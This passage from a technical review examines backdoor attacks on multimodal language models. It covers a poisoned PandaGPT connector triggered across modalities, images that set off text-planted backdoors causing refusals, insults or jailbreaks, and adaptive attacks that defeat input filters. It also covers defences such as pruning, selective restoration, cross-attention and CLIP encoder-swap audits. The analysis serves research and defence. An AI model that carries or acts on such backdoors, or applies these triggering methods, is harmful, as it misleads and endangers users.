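where $z$ is the connector's output for the altered input, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first part turns the output towards the centre and the second also brings its length into line. Either part alone was enough for success rates of at least 96% in tests of a backdoor planted through images. This is the method behind adversarial illusions with a different target, a point in the poisoned region instead of the embedding of a real sentence.

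The table gives the average cosine similarity to the centre before and after steering for PandaGPT. It also gives the attack success rates for PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, a similar model whose developers fine-tuned its language model differently.

| Planted through | Triggered through | Similarity before | Similarity after | Success, PandaGPT | Success, NExT-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 0.542 | 0.997 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
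| Image | Audio | 0.229 | 0.993 | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Image | Text | 0.245 | 0.992 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Audio | Image | 0.194 | 0.984 | 74.5% | 96.0% |
| Audio | Audio | 0.367 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Audio | Text | 0.226 | 0.995 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Text | Image | 0.466 | 0.964 | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Text | Audio | 0.294 | 0.952 | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Text | Text | 0.357 | 0.998 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues report that the attack also worked on ChatBridge, which has a different type of connector.

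Even in the poisoned modality, ordinary inputs start well away from the centre. A random image has a similarity of 0.54 to the centre of a region planted through an image, so the 99.5% in the first row also comes from steered images. Inputs from other modalities usually start further away, as the modality gap predicts, except with the backdoor planted through text, where images start closer to the centre than other texts do.

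On PandaGPT, the weak pair is a backdoor planted through audio and triggered through images, which succeeds 74.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large initial distance, since the pair starts with the lowest similarity in the table. That can't be the whole explanation, because after steering, these images were closer to their centre (0.984) than images and sounds steered towards the text backdoor were to theirs (0.964 and 0.952), yet they succeeded less often. The region in which the language model gives the phrase may be smaller around some centres than others.

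Success also depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the input. The image results in the table allow each pixel value to change by up to 32, twice the common limit of 16. At a limit of 16, image triggers on PandaGPT succeeded 96.5% of the time when the backdoor was planted through images, 66.0% when it was planted through text and 18.0% when it was planted through audio. At a limit of 8, the rates were 92.5%, 14.5% and 1.5%. Image triggers therefore needed much larger pixel changes to activate a backdoor planted through text or audio than one planted through images.

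### What the backdoor adds

Wang and colleagues ran unaltered inputs through each poisoned connector and never got the attacker's phrase, a leakage rate of 0.0%. They tested only inputs of the poisoned modality, but inputs of other modalities mostly lie further from the region and seem even less likely to trigger the backdoor by accident. The backdoor therefore doesn't spread to other modalities by itself.

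A leakage rate of zero doesn't prove that clean inputs are unaffected, because it is based only on finished answers. *ProjLens* (2026) studied backdoors planted in the connector of LLaVA, an open model for images and text, with ordinary visual triggers. One of these backdoors made the model refuse to answer when an image contained a certain kind of noise. The model never gave this refusal on clean images, but a normalised measure of the refusal's probability rose from 13% in the original model to 51% in the backdoored one. The poisoned connector shifted all images in the same direction and shifted triggered ones further. Some of the rise could come from fine-tuning in general, since the comparison was with the original model, not one fine-tuned on clean data.

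In the most important control, Wang and colleagues altered inputs directly to make PandaGPT produce the phrase with an unpoisoned connector. This worked for 81.5% of images, 98.5% of sounds and 99.2% of texts. With the backdoor planted through images, the rates were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. The backdoor thus raised the rate by 18 percentage points for images, the modality the attacker used to plant it, but by only 0.7 points for sounds and 0.2 points for texts, where cross-modal activation would show.

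The other two backdoors look even weaker against the same control. The backdoor planted through audio succeeded with 74.5% of images and 98.5% of texts, both below the rates for a clean connector. The one planted through text did better than the clean connector with images, at 92.5%, but worse with sounds, at 95.0%. So in three of the six cross-modal pairs on PandaGPT, the attack did worse with the backdoor than direct optimisation did without it. The comparison is approximate because Wang and colleagues ran the control alongside the image backdoor, and the other two may use different prompts. Still, a high success rate through a second modality is weak evidence that a backdoor was involved.

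This is less surprising given that the language model is frozen. The vectors that make it produce the phrase exist whether or not anyone poisons the connector, and a thorough search can find inputs that a clean connector maps to them. Poisoning makes some of these vectors easier to reach, mainly from the poisoned modality. With the image backdoor, a pixel limit of 8 was enough for 92.5% success, more than direct optimisation achieved on the clean connector. Trigger inversion searches for the smallest input change that makes a model behave as if a trigger were present. Such changes also exist for a clean connector, which complicates the method.

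Wang and colleagues see the backdoor's main advantage as requiring less access. They say that direct optimisation needs repeated contact with the deployed model and detailed feedback from it, whereas an attacker who knows the centre of the poisoned region can prepare inputs offline, using only the encoder and the connector. But to poison the connector, the attacker has to compute gradients through the language model, and so must already have a copy of it. Every part of PandaGPT is public, so the same attacker could also run the direct attack offline. The backdoor still has two advantages over the direct attack: each new input takes less computation because it doesn't require a pass through the language model, and the same fixed target works for all later inputs.

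But the attacker has to persuade the victim to install a particular connector. The attacker also has to pair each altered input with a prompt that matches the one used in poisoning. This is easy for an attacker who types their own question, but harder for one who plants an image on a web page for other people's chatbots to read.

Of the three input types in these experiments, only the altered images could be submitted to the model as they are. For text, Wang and colleagues altered ImageBind's embeddings of sentences, and there may be no sentence that produces the altered embedding. They describe this as a diagnostic, not a practical attack. For audio, they altered computed sound features, so an attacker would still have to produce a recording with those features.

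The attack did much better than conventional triggers planted in the same connector. A fixed patch succeeded 66.8% of the time, a faint overlay 70.8%, and TrojVLM, an earlier attack designed for models that combine images and language, 39.0%. But a fixed trigger needs no further computation once it exists, and anyone can paste it onto any picture. The closest equivalent without a backdoor is a universal perturbation, a single change applied to every input. On the clean connector, it succeeded with 97% of text embeddings but never with images or sounds. If a backdoor poisoned through images responded to one fixed sound, that would be much stronger evidence that it spreads across modalities than success with inputs optimised one at a time.

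### Repairing the connector

Wang and colleagues tried two repairs on the connector poisoned through images: fine-tuning on clean data, and pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem inactive or suspicious. They measured caption quality with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in a reference caption. The unrepaired connector scored about 0.185.

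| Repair | Caption score | Image trigger | Audio trigger | Text trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 0.191 | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 epochs | 0.188 | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Pruning 30% | 0.171 | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Pruning 40% | 0.165 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, but their control makes this hard to tell. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the attack's success rates are 81.0%, 99.2% and 99.5%. Direct optimisation has almost the same rates, 81.5%, 98.5% and 99.2%, on a connector that never had a backdoor. The match may be a coincidence, because the first attack searches for the centre of the region and direct optimisation searches for the phrase itself. But if attacks can succeed this often on a clean connector, a high success rate after fine-tuning doesn't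 show that the backdoor survived.

Pruning has little effect up to 30% but a large effect at 40%, where the caption score is about 11% lower than without pruning. Wang and colleagues consider this loss too large. An operator with reason to distrust a connector might accept it, although a quarter of the text triggers would still work.

A more selective repair is possible when the defender has the clean connector from which the suspect one was trained. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to a poisoned connector's weights raise the loss on clean data more than the same changes do in a clean connector. Their method looks for the output channels most sensitive to such changes and resets only those to their original values, so that the connector keeps most of what it has learned since.

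They tested the repair on image captioning with two models and six attacks that use image triggers. Without a defence, most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. After the repair, none succeeded more than 1.7% of the time, and caption quality fell by at most about 4%. In the same tests, fine-tuning on clean data completely eliminated a faint overlay trigger but left a patch trigger with a 99% success rate, so its success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another.

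Selective restoration might also work on the PandaGPT backdoor, but Liu and colleagues' attacks use fixed triggers, which an attacker doesn't recompute after the repair. Inputs optimised against the restored connector could still reach the frozen language model's phrase, as they can with a clean connector. The method also needs a trusted original, and a PandaGPT user who has one and has not trained the connector further can reinstall it instead.

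### Comparing weights with a clean copy

A defender with a clean copy of the connector can also compare the two sets of weights. The connector poisoned through images had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the clean one, and the other two were above 0.97. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is hard to notice.

The figures are less reassuring when expressed as relative change, which is the size of the difference between the two sets of weights divided by the size of the original weights. The relative change was 0.064 for the connector poisoned through images, 0.214 for text and 0.238 for audio. A cosine of 0.97 therefore corresponds to a difference about a quarter the size of the original weights, which anyone comparing the two sets would notice. But the difference is hard to interpret because honest fine-tuning also changes a connector. A defender would need to know how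 much connectors normally change when developers train them on clean data for similar tasks.

The average similarity for the whole file may also hide the change that carries the backdoor. In the LLaVA connectors that *ProjLens* examined, the overall change in the weights looked diffuse, with no neurons dedicated to the trigger. Yet the backdoor depended on a low-rank part of that change, which acts along only a few directions. Adding just that part to a clean connector raised the attack success rate from 0% to 89.1%. Comparing the main directions of change might therefore reveal more than the average similarity does.

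Wang and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their connectors cryptographically and keep reproducible training records. A signature shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, which stops a third party from swapping in a poisoned copy. It doesn't protect users if the publisher is the attacker, and in that case there may also be no clean copy for comparison.

### Filtering the inputs

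The attack depends on finely computed changes to the input, so a defender can try to destroy them before the image reaches the encoder. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reduced the success rate of image triggers on the poisoned PandaGPT connector to 0.0% at all three quality levels tested, with little loss of caption quality. Moderate blurring had the same effect. But reducing the image to 64 brightness levels left 98.9% of the triggers working.

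These results are for an attacker who doesn't expect the filter. An adaptive attacker includes an approximation of JPEG compression in the search, so that the image still reaches the target after compression. This brought the success rate back to between 82.5% and 93.0%, and an adaptive attack against blurring brought it back to at least 97%. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with adversarial illusions on the clean ImageBind encoder, where compression cut the success rate from 100% to 5% and an adaptive attack raised it to 88%.

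Reconstructing the image has worked better so far. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2025) passed each image through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The reconstruction keeps the visible content but loses much of the fine pattern that the attack needs. They made ten slightly different reconstructions of each image and took a majority vote over the results. When a generator produced pictures from the ImageBind embeddings of illusions, 62% showed the attacker's target without the defence, and none did with it.

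Akbarian and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the autoencoder and let the search run through it. No attack succeeded within 3,000 steps, and the similarity to the target stayed below 0.19 for most of the altered images. They attribute this partly to the autoencoder disrupting the gradients that guide the search. An attack that doesn't use those gradients, like the query-based search that Zhang and colleagues used on Titan, might therefore do better.

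Another option is to make the system less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Liao and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and added a small network after each one, which they trained on altered inputs. They trained less than 1% of the parameters and raised accuracy under attack by up to 47 percentage points. Like the autoencoder, this method defends against adversarial inputs in general, and they tested it on clean encoders. It would not remove a poisoned connector, but it could make it harder for an altered input to reach the region that triggers the backdoor.

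## A text backdoor triggered through images

Poisoning PandaGPT's connector left the language model untouched. In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues (not the group that poisoned the connector) study the opposite case, which they call backdoor infection. An attacker alters an image to set off a backdoor that someone has already planted in the language model using text alone. The vision encoder is clean. The attacker knows the model's weights, the original text trigger and the response it produces, but doesn't change the weights.

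The attacker plants the backdoor through text and triggers it through an image, because each is thought to be the easier route for that step. A few hundred poisoned text examples can plant a backdoor in a language model. Planting one through images is thought to be harder because vision encoders are large and developers usually freeze them. For the trigger, a small change to an image is harder to notice than a strange word in a prompt. The difficulty of planting a backdoor through images is debatable, however. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), fine-tuning only the vision encoder was enough to plant several backdoors, and one that made the model refuse requests worked almost every time.

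An audit of the vision encoder would reveal nothing, because nobody has tampered with it. But the text trigger still works, so a defender who tests the language model with text might find the backdoor.

### Why an image vector might act as a word

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. In the models that Wang and colleagues attack, the encoder and connector turn an image into a series of vectors of the same length, roughly one for each patch of the picture. The language model receives both series joined into one and processes them with self-attention, in which each position collects information from the others:

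$$h_i'=\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_V h_j,\qquad a_{ij}\propto\exp\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each $i$. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the same for every position. Apart from position information, nothing in the calculation labels a vector as coming from an image or from text.

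Suppose a backdoored model answers "Stupid" whenever the prompt contains the word "OpenAI". A user asks "What are those?" about a picture of cats, and the attacker has altered the picture so that one of its vectors equals the vector $t$ of the word "OpenAI":

$$\big(C(E(x+\delta))\big)_i=t\quad\text{for some position } i$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $C$ the connector, $x$ the picture and $\delta$ the alteration. The language model then receives the trigger's vector even though the word is nowhere in the prompt.

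Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this is enough. In a model with self-attention, the trigger should work whenever its embedding appears among the input vectors, because content matters more than position or modality. They base this on the observation that text triggers work in different places in a prompt. If the hypothesis holds and the image encoder and connector are invertible, every text trigger has an image counterpart that is exactly as effective, which an attacker could find by running the connector and then the encoder backwards from $t$ to a picture.

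Invertibility is a strong assumption because an image that produces a given word's vector is hard to compute and may not exist. A connector that turns vectors of 1,000 numbers into vectors of 4,000 can reach only a surface of at most 1,000 dimensions in the larger space, and a particular word's vector will almost certainly lie off it. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) reports a failed attempt to match an image's embedding to a text prompt's, and attributes the failure to the modality gap. The gap is wide at the language model's input. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors of ordinary image patches with every word embedding in a LLaVA-type model. For most patches, even the closest word had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 and was usually unrelated to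 the picture.

In practice, Wang and colleagues replace inversion with a search for pixel changes that bring the image's vectors close to the trigger's, as in adversarial illusions. This requires gradients only through the encoder and connector, which are much smaller than the language model. But the corollary depends on an exact match, and the search gives only an approximate one, so experiments are needed to test whether it sets off the backdoor.

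### The 208 backdoored models

Wang and colleagues used 13 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They took four behaviours and four types of trigger from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for backdoors in language models. The behaviours are refusing harmless requests, insulting the user, complying with harmful requests (a jailbreak), and labelling every film review negative. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of the 16 pairs of trigger and behaviour, which produced 208 backdoored models.

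Each training set contained 200 clean prompts and the same prompts with the trigger added, but no images. Training used LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights to a model and adjusts only those. In text-only tests, the triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time, except for jailbreaks, which succeeded between 59% and 92% of the time.

Wang and colleagues excluded 26 of the 208 models from a test with real photographs. Some gave only empty or non-English answers. Others showed the attacker's behaviour every time, even without a trigger, so a trigger could not raise the rate.

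To compare models with such different starting points, they use a Relative Improvement score. Let $A_0$ be the attack success rate without a trigger, $A_{\text{text}}$ the rate with the text trigger and $A_{\text{image}}$ the rate with the image trigger:

$$\text{ReI}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{A_{\text{image}}-A_0}{A_{\text{text}}-A_0} & \text{if } A_{\text{image}}\ge A_0\\[2ex]\dfrac{A_{\text{image}}-A_0}{A_0} & \text{if } A_{\text{image}}<A_0\end{cases}$$

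If a model shows the behaviour 5% of the time without a trigger, 65% with the text trigger and 35% with the image trigger, the score is 30/60, or 0.5, because the image trigger raises the rate half as much as the text trigger does. If the image trigger instead lowered the rate to 3%, the score would be −2/5, or −0.4.

The score can exceed 1 when the text trigger is weak. With a black image, one jailbreak backdoor in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen-2-VL worked 13.1% of the time without a trigger, 68.7% with the text trigger and 77.8% with the image version, for a score of 1.16. When the text trigger has no effect, the score is undefined. This happened with photographs in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3, where one text trigger for insults never worked but its image version worked 14.5% of the time. A high score is hard to interpret without the three rates used to calculate it.

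### Inserting the trigger's vector

For most of the results in *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues took the vectors that the connector produced for an unaltered image, overwrote some of them with the trigger's word embedding, and passed the result to the language model. This tests the hypothesis directly, but it does not show whether any picture could produce those vectors.

In the main test, they overwrote 10% of the vectors of a plain black or white image. With black images, the attack success rate rose in about five-sixths of the 208 models, and the average rise across all 208 was 20 percentage points. The table gives the average rise in percentage points over the 13 models for each pair.

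| Behaviour | BadNets trigger | CTBA trigger | Sleeper trigger | VPI trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | +55 | +32 | +21 | +24 |
| Insulting the user | +30 | +29 | +2 | +9 |
| Jailbreak | +22 | +19 | +15 | +19 |
| Labelling reviews negative | +21 | +11 | −3 | +10 |

The BadNets trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt, transfers best. In LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, one copy of its vector among a photograph's vectors raised refusals from 0% to 56%, and five copies raised them to 99.5%. The VPI trigger, a short phrase at the start of the prompt, often fails to transfer. In the same model, the VPI trigger for refusals worked every time as text, but never when its vectors replaced up to 40% of a photograph's vectors. The VPI trigger for insults also worked every time as text, but it worked only 8% of the time when its vectors replaced 30% of the photograph's and 58%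 of the time when they replaced 40%.

This difference counts against the claim that position hardly matters. A model that saw "BadMagic" in random places during training has learned to respond to it anywhere, while one that saw a phrase only at the start of a prompt may have learned to respond to it only there. Tolerance of position would then come from how the attacker planted the trigger, not from self-attention. The Sleeper trigger complicates the comparison, because Wang and colleagues describe it as several words at random places, whereas *BackdoorLLM* uses the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start. If the training data used the benchmark's version, the two triggers with a fixed position transfer worst for every behaviour except jailbreaks, where VPI and CTBA are level.

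*Under the Skin* gives as its headline figure that infection can improve the attack success rate by up to 330%, which also seems to come from inserted vectors. Wang and colleagues do not show the calculation, but they attribute the figure to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, and one pair of that model's results fits. With photographs, the CTBA text trigger produced insults 18.5% of the time, while ten copies of the trigger's vector among the image vectors produced them 80% of the time. The increase is 61.5 points, or about 332% of 18.5.

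The percentage is large because the starting point was small. The same text trigger had succeeded 96.5% of the time without an image and 91% of the time with a black one. The success rate also varied erratically with the number of inserted vectors, at 71% for one copy, 27% for five and 80% for ten. This test did not include the search for pixels, so no altered photograph achieved these rates.

Some of the backdoored models also show the backdoor behavior when given an image with no trigger in it. With three of its four insult backdoors, the smallest Qwen-2-VL insulted the user at most 3% of the time when given neither an image nor a trigger. When Wang and colleagues added a black image to the same prompts, it did so between 92% and 97% of the time. The largest InternVL-3 with a refusal backdoor refused to describe any photograph, whichever of the four triggers it had learned. Training on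 text alone seems to have left these models unstable with images.

The models could therefore be reacting partly to unusual input in general when vectors are inserted. Inserting the vector of an ordinary word in the same positions would show how much of the effect depends on the trigger, but Wang and colleagues report no such control. The missing control matters less for models such as LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which never misbehaved on photographs without a trigger and reacted very differently from one trigger to another.

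Other work also suggests that language models treat words and image patches differently. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors of some image patches in PaliGemma, another open model for images and text, with the vectors of the closest words. The model's attention to those positions then increased, most in the early and late layers. An inserted word vector may therefore stand out among image vectors, while a vector from a real picture, which only approximates the word, may not.

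In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that image vectors carry meaning that text can express, but in a different form from word embeddings. Averaged over 15 models and the layers studied, 68% of image vectors had an interpretable match among the vectors a language model computes for words in a sentence, compared with 32% among plain word embeddings. Even at the language model's input, image vectors most resembled text vectors from its middle layers. A picture can therefore share a word's meaning but not the vector that triggers a backdoor.

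### Searching for pixels

Wang and colleagues tested the whole attack on actual images, using only eight of the backdoored models because of the computation required. For each model, they took 100 photographs and the prompt "Describe the image" and ran the search for up to 500 steps, checking after each step whether the model gave the attacker's response. They compared the attack with a baseline search that computes gradients through the entire model and optimizes directly for that response.

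The table compares these results with those for inserted vectors on photographs, using the same eight models, the same prompt and 10% of the vectors overwritten. A dash means the search timed out without success.

| Model | Behaviour and trigger | No trigger | Vectors inserted | Pixels, matching the trigger's vector | Pixels, whole-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | Insult, BadNets | 0% | 100% | – | – |
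| Gemma-3 (4B) | Refusal, BadNets | 0% | 100% | 4% | – |
| InternVL-3 (1B) | Insult, BadNets | 0% | 68.5% | 48% | 71% |
| InternVL-3 (2B) | Refusal, VPI | 0% | 89.5% | 83% | 24% |
| InternVL-3 (8B) | Refusal, Sleeper | 0% | 65% | 4% | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | Insult, BadNets | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | Insult, BadNets | 0% | 79% | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B) | Refusal, CTBA | 16% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

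Matching the trigger's vector worked on at least some images for five of the eight models, compared with three for the baseline. On those five, the method solved between 4% and 100% of images. If timeouts count as zero, it solved 30% of all images and the baseline solved 24%. Inserted vectors succeeded about 86% of the time on the same models.

The models where the hypothesis looks strongest also show the widest gap between inserting vectors and searching for pixels. Inserting the vector of "BadMagic" worked every time on both Gemma models and on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, but the pixel search solved four images on one of them and none on the other two. The vector can trigger the backdoor from the image side, but a picture that produces the vector is hard to find. A longer search might do better, but Wang and colleagues don't report how close the vectors came to their target, so it is unclear whether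 the failed searches ran out of time or reached the limit of what the encoder can produce.

The clearest advantage of matching vectors is that it takes less computation. On the largest LLaVA model, each step took about 11 trillion operations, compared with 233 trillion for the baseline. On the smallest InternVL model, where the vision encoder makes up much of the model, matching vectors reduced computation by less than a third, and the baseline solved more images. There is less evidence that the alterations are also harder to see. Wang and colleagues show one example in which their method changed the picture much less than the baseline did, but say that in most other settings the changes were of similar size.

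Neither search ran on a model without a backdoor. In the PandaGPT experiments, direct optimisation on a clean connector often did as well as the backdoor. The same could be true of refusals here, since ordinary models refuse some requests and an altered picture might provoke a refusal. The largest LLaVA model also refused 16% of photographs without any trigger, so some of its 100% would have occurred without the attack. The experiment shows that an attacker can sometimes cause the behaviour by altering pixels, but not how much the planted backdoor helps.

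### Cross-attention as a barrier

Wang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models that use self-attention for both modalities, and propose the main alternative, cross-attention, as a defence. In this design the image vectors never join the series of word vectors. The language model applies self-attention to text alone, and separate layers let the text consult the image:

$$h_i'=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}}a_{ij}\,W_V h_j\;+\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{image}}b_{ik}\,W_V^{\text{cross}}v_k$$

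Here $v_k$ are the image vectors and $b_{ik}$ are weights from a second comparison, which has its own matrices. The two parts can also be in separate layers, one after the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama models with vision, in which a cross-attention layer follows every fourth self-attention layer. If the word embedding of a trigger appears among the $v_k$, it passes through matrices fitted to image features during training and never enters the text series, where the backdoor was trained to respond to it.

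To test this, Wang and colleagues backdoored the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which is not among the 13 models. They overwrote 10% to 90% of its image vectors with the trigger's embedding, using photographs and eight pairs of trigger and behaviour. The success rate stayed at 0%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in four of the eight pairs the text trigger worked less than 20% of the time on photographs, and in two of those it never worked. If the text trigger fails, we can't tell whether cross-attention blocks the image version. Of the four pairs with a strong text trigger, two use the VPI phrase, which often fails to transfer in self-attention models too. That leaves two informative pairs, both for refusals, with text success rates of 100% and 71.5%.

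The test also covers only word vectors placed among image vectors. Cross-attention still adds image information to the text series, because the model needs it to answer questions about pictures. An adaptive attacker could optimise an image for its effect after the cross-attention layers instead of reproducing a word embedding at the input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might target the attention layers directly and suggest adding other measures, such as consistency checks between modalities.

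Cross-attention has drawbacks, though recent work suggests that they are smaller than its reputation implies. Wang and colleagues cite the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), in which Llama's approach does worse on image-and-text benchmarks than fine-tuning the whole model. Such comparisons don't separate the effect of the design from differences in training. In *CASA* (2025), Böhle, Royer and colleagues trained both designs under the same conditions from the same text-only language model, and cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average. Converting a finished model, Qwen2.5-VL, to cross-attention lowered its scores by 6.8% on average, and its score on questions about infographics fell from about 75 to 57.

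Cross-attention also has advantages unrelated to security. In a test that simulated live video captioning, it used about a fifth of the memory and processed more than five times as many frames per second. The added layers can be large, and in the biggest Llama 3 model they have about 100 billion parameters, but a variant that replaces some self-attention layers avoids most of this increase. Even so, Böhle and colleagues note that most recent leading models insert image vectors directly into the text series, so Wang and colleagues exploit the usual design.

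A design by Kim and colleagues may offer a compromise. They kept image vectors in the same series as the words but gave them their own versions of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and made two other changes. Their 3-billion-parameter model outperformed an ordinary 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on several benchmarks that depend on vision. This design would process a trigger's embedding in an image position differently from the word itself, which might weaken infection without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues designed it to improve performance and did not test it against backdoors.

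## Component-swap audits of CLIP

Replacing one encoder at a time with a clean copy can show which of CLIP's two encoders carries a backdoor. Kunlan Xiang, Haomiao Yang and Wenbo Jiang did this for several known attacks in *Beyond Native Success* (June 2026). The swaps are part of DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), an audit that tests whether a backdoor still works when a developer uses the model for a task other than the attacker's original one.

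### What each test fixes

A developer can use CLIP's image vectors, its text vectors, or the similarity scores between them. A photo classifier may need only the image vectors, while a search engine needs the scores. Each DIFE test covers one backdoored model in one use. Before running it, the auditor specifies which output the application uses, where the trigger enters, what counts as success, and which clean result to compare with.

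In a reranking test, for example, the application reads the score and the trigger is a word in the query. Success means that an image of the attacker's target class comes first in a fixed list. The reference is the ranking of the same list for the same query without the word, and the result is a difference:

$$\Delta m=m_{\text{triggered}}-m_{\text{reference}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of queries for which a target image comes first. A negative value means the trigger pushes target images down the list.

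Some triggers can't enter some applications. A sticker on a photograph can't appear in a text query, and a trigger word can't appear in an application that accepts only images. Xiang and colleagues mark these cases as not applicable instead of giving them a zero. A zero means that the attack failed even though the trigger was present, which is some evidence of safety, whereas a case with no trigger gives no evidence either way. Counting these cases as zeros would also understate how well a backdoor works. If it succeeds every time in two applications and can't enter four others, its average success rate would be 33% instead of 100%.

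### Swapping one encoder at a time

Xiang and colleagues reproduced five published attacks on a small version of CLIP. For most of the tests they used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A clean and a poisoned copy of each encoder allow four combinations, and the table gives the share of triggered images that each combination assigned to the attacker's class.

| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
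|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Contrastive poisoning (Carlini and Terzis) | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |

When both encoders are clean, 9.88% of images with the BadEncoder trigger are classified as the target class, which is the usual baseline for ten classes. Poisoning only the image encoder raises this to 99.98%, while poisoning only the text encoder leaves it unchanged.

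The BadEncoder row mainly confirms that the method works, because that attack changes only the image encoder. The other two rows are more informative because their attacks use contrastive training, which can change either encoder. In both, the poisoned text encoder adds almost nothing, which supports the earlier argument that a patch backdoor planted through varied captions ends up in the image encoder.

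To turn such results into a diagnosis, DIFE calculates how much of the whole effect each encoder reproduces alone. For the image encoder, the ratio is

$$R_{\text{image}}=\frac{a_{\text{image}}-a_{\text{clean}}}{a_{\text{both}}-a_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $a$ is the success rate and the subscript names the poisoned encoders. A similar ratio covers the text encoder, and a third measures what only the two together produce. With BadEncoder the image ratio is 1 and the other two are 0. DIFE attributes a backdoor to one encoder only if the whole effect is at least 0.05, the encoder's ratio exceeds 0.70, and that ratio is at least 0.20 above the next one.

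This rule doesn't work when each encoder carries the backdoor independently. In the aeroplane-for-sheep attack by Yang and colleagues, changing either encoder alone produced nearly the full effect. Both ratios would be close to 1, neither would exceed the other by 0.20, and replacing one encoder would leave most of the attack in place.

Swapping also requires encoders that still fit together. CLIP's training depends only on dot products, and these stay the same if one rotation $R$ turns all the vectors of both encoders:

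$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x\cdot y$$

Two CLIP models trained separately can therefore work equally well while using different directions for the same meaning. Pairing the image encoder from one with the text encoder from the other would fail even without a backdoor. The swaps worked here because every copy started from the same OpenAI weights. An auditor should still check that each mixed pair classifies clean images correctly.

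### Why the same backdoor can vanish in a search engine

The BadEncoder attack also worked against a classifier trained on the poisoned model's image vectors, with a success rate of 0.9996. Its success rate in image–text retrieval was 0.0001, and the other two attacks in the table showed the same contrast. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor takes effect when an application uses the component that contains it, and is weaker when the application bypasses that component.

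But retrieval also uses the image encoder, and it makes the same comparison as zero-shot classification, where the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time. More likely, the searched collection contained no patched pictures, so nothing set off the backdoor. As the test is described, the trigger could be in either the image or the text, and it is unclear which images, if any, carried the patch. If none did, the result would be "not applicable" under DIFE's own rule.

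The figure still shows that a corrupted image encoder doesn't noticeably disturb text searches over ordinary photographs. It doesn't cover search engines to which the attacker can upload patched pictures, and the zero-shot results suggest that those pictures would rank high for queries naming the target class.

### A caption attack that lost its strength

Attackers can also put the trigger in the captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paired pictures of boats with captions about other things and added a trigger word or sentence to those captions. In CLIP models trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, a boat picture was the top result for 92.7% of queries with the trigger word and 98.7% with the trigger sentence, compared with 0.4% in an unpoisoned model. CleanCLIP reduced these rates only to 90.7% and 86.6%.

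The backdoor was far weaker when Xiang and colleagues reproduced it than Yao and colleagues had reported. A target image appeared in the top five results for 7.5% of triggered queries, compared with about 99% in the original report. The best of eight configurations reached 21.5%. In the swap test, all four combinations of encoders scored between 0.0009 and 0.0013, so there was no effect to attribute to either encoder.

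Xiang and colleagues conclude from this that poisoning captions doesn't give an attacker control of the text encoder, but that goes beyond their evidence. Their models started from OpenAI's finished weights, which may be harder to poison than a model trained from scratch. One of their reranking tests also had almost no room for improvement, because the target already came first 98.5% of the time without the trigger, compared with 96.0% with it. In the original experiments, triggered text clearly controlled which images came back, so the weak effect found in the audit applies to the audited models and not to the published attack.

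### A backdoor outside both encoders

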